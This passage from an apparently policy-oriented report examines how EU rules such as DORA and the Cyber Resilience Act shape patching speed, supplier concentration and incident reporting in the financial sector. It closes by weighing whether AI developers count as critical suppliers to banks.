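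Attackers made many attempts to exploit the PHP flaws of October but had no known success in the first days. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a report only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw, and attempts alone may not count. The PHP Foundation might qualify as an organization that supports open-source projects, but the lighter duties for such organizations begin only in December 2027. Each maker of routers that contain PHP would have had to report an attack on its own products separately, but had no duty yet to supply a fix.

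The directive would have worked better for Copy Fail. CISA listed the flaw two days after it became public, so the default deadline was 15 May. But no rule required anyone to pass on the fix faster during the four weeks before the announcement. The Cyber Resilience Act's "without delay" requirement might in future apply to a company that sells a Linux distribution, although the courts would have to decide whether four weeks is a delay.

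Financial rules may slow fixes down. Financial firms have to test changes and control how they introduce them, and the CrowdStrike failure showed why. ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) acknowledges that these processes can delay defenses against fast-moving threats. The board's warning adds that many critical patches arriving at once could force firms to choose between staying exposed and testing less.

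DORA lets firms set their own patching deadlines and requires them to have emergency patching procedures. A bank could therefore test ordinary fixes for a week, but test a fix for only an hour if attackers are already using the flaw. The calculation in the section on outages favors this approach. But a bank that expects its supervisor to criticize outages more harshly than slow patching will still test everything for a week, so how supervisors react to outages and slow patching may matter more than what the rules allow.

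### Could official oversight increase concentration?

A bank's buyers may take a supplier's place on an official list as a sign of quality. If regulators watch Amazon and Microsoft but not a smaller rival, choosing the rival is harder to defend when something goes wrong. The authorities have tried to prevent this. According to Financial News, designation is not the same as authorization, and firms stay responsible for their own suppliers. The UK rules forbid a critical third party from suggesting that its status means regulators approve of it.

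The paperwork is probably a stronger pressure. Suppose checking one supplier properly costs a bank €20,000 a year, however much it buys. Buying four services from four suppliers then costs €80,000 in checks, while buying all four from one costs €20,000. Suppliers must also answer questionnaires and accept audits. If this costs each supplier €200,000 a year, one with 20 financial customers needs €10,000 from each to cover it, while one with 2,000 needs €100. So although DORA requires firms to consider concentration, its paperwork makes concentrating cheaper.

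Some of the rules, however, discourage concentration. Fees and inspections fall only on the named suppliers, and exit plans make it easier to leave them. But if regulators base the fees on income from financial services, the fees will be small for each customer and unlikely to change anyone's choice of supplier. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect. The three largest cloud providers' share of worldwide cloud spending has barely changed since 2023, but finance is only part of that market, and the European list was less than a year old at the last count.

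A regulator could limit the effect by standardizing the checks. If one audit of a small supplier satisfied all its financial customers, the supplier in the example would pay for one audit to cover 20 customers. Shared audits would also let a bank spread its purchases across more suppliers at little extra cost, though all the customers would rely on the same auditor to notice a problem.

### How many incidents start at suppliers

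Incident reports under DORA have produced the first official figures for the whole EU financial sector. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). About 29%, or roughly 980, began with a failure at a third party. Only 10% of incidents involved cybersecurity, and a third of those were attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic.

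"Third party" here includes other financial firms and infrastructure as well as software suppliers. Two of the year's largest events did not involve a software company. On 27 February a storage component in TARGET, the system Europe's central banks use to settle payments, failed in a way nobody had seen before in similar systems. Large payments stopped for about ten hours, and some people received their salaries or pensions late. On 28 April a power cut in Spain and Portugal shut bank branches and left customers without internet access, although the large banks' data centers kept running on generators.

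The figures also count reports, and every firm affected by a failure files its own. The European Supervisory Authorities note that many small banks share the same large providers, so one failure can generate dozens of reports. A single failure that affects all 200 of a supplier's customers is counted as 200 incidents, the same as if 200 suppliers had each failed one customer. The 29% is therefore a poor measure of how often suppliers fail, but it does reflect how many firms their failures reach.

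Most of the incidents did limited damage. Almost 60% affected no clients or fewer than 1,000. Firms reported that about half cost nothing or less than €1,000, but some had probably left out staff time. They gave no cost for another 15%. The authorities also excluded the roughly 15% of notified incidents that had no final report by 5 February 2026, so slow and complicated cases are the most likely to be missing.

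About one in five cyber incidents at euro-area banks began at a third-party provider, according to a narrower figure from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the area's largest banks. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* reported the figure in November 2026. At these banks too, malicious actions caused a relatively small share of major incidents.

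Both sets of figures would justify less concern about attacks on suppliers if the threat had stayed the same, but the EU-wide data end in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They also describe a typical year, and an attack on the scale of Change Healthcare could follow a decade of such years.

### The debate in late 2026

European supervisors have reacted to AI faster than American ones. In May 2026 the ECB was already telling banks to fix flaws more quickly, while US regulators had set no formal expectations (Pape 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). On 7 July the ECB wrote to bank chief executives, asking them to speed up patching and check whether their supplier management was still adequate, according to Capco's *The ECB and ESRB’s wake-up call*. The banks had until 31 October to send in plans.

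Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave poor scores to nearly three-quarters. Even if suppliers released every fix on the day they found a flaw, many banks would be slow to install it.

Others put more of the blame on the suppliers. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. In *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (EBA, 2026), the three EU authorities had already named external dependencies as a key vulnerability.

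The authorities could act on slow patching by big suppliers without a new law, because DORA's overseers can already recommend how a critical supplier rolls out patches. The overseers can also demand data on how long each supplier takes to fix severe flaws, and publishing it would add pressure. The published figures would have to separate the supplier's time from the customer's. The supplier controls the whole delay for a hosted service, but when banks install the software themselves, a supplier that released a fix in two days might appear slow if its customers took two months to install it. A published ranking might also tempt suppliers to rush fixes and cause outages, unless it counted defective updates too.

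#### AI developers as suppliers

Banks that use AI to find and repair flaws depend on the companies that develop the models. DORA counts any outside company that provides software or data analysis as a supplier, so an AI developer with bank customers already belongs in those banks' registers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the European list of November 2025 or among the nine British suppliers, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, are on both. In January 2026 a committee of British members of parliament urged the Treasury to name the critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury has so far named the cloud companies.

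The ESRB warned in June that financial firms were coming to depend on a few AI developers, which depend in turn on cloud providers and open-source components. Its July study gave the example of Anthropic suspending access to its strongest models, citing US export controls. The ESRB described Project Glasswing as effectively halted, though Anthropic was widening access again by August. If banks had relied on those models to test every patch, a US government decision could have slowed patching across Europe for weeks.

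DORA's fourth criterion, how hard a supplier is to replace, may keep AI developers off the list for now. A bank that uses a model only to scan its code can probably switch to a competitor's within days, but one that has built its patch testing around a model and spent months checking how far it can trust the results would need much longer. Supervisors could ask banks to rehearse a week of patching without their usual model, which would show how dependent they are before anyone has to decide on a designation.

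Supplier oversight would also cover only one of the risks that AI developers pose to banks. An overseer would check whether the service is reliable and secure for the banks that buy it, but not what a criminal with a stolen account could do with the same model against a bank that isn't a customer. That risk falls under the EU's AI Act, which has stricter rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.
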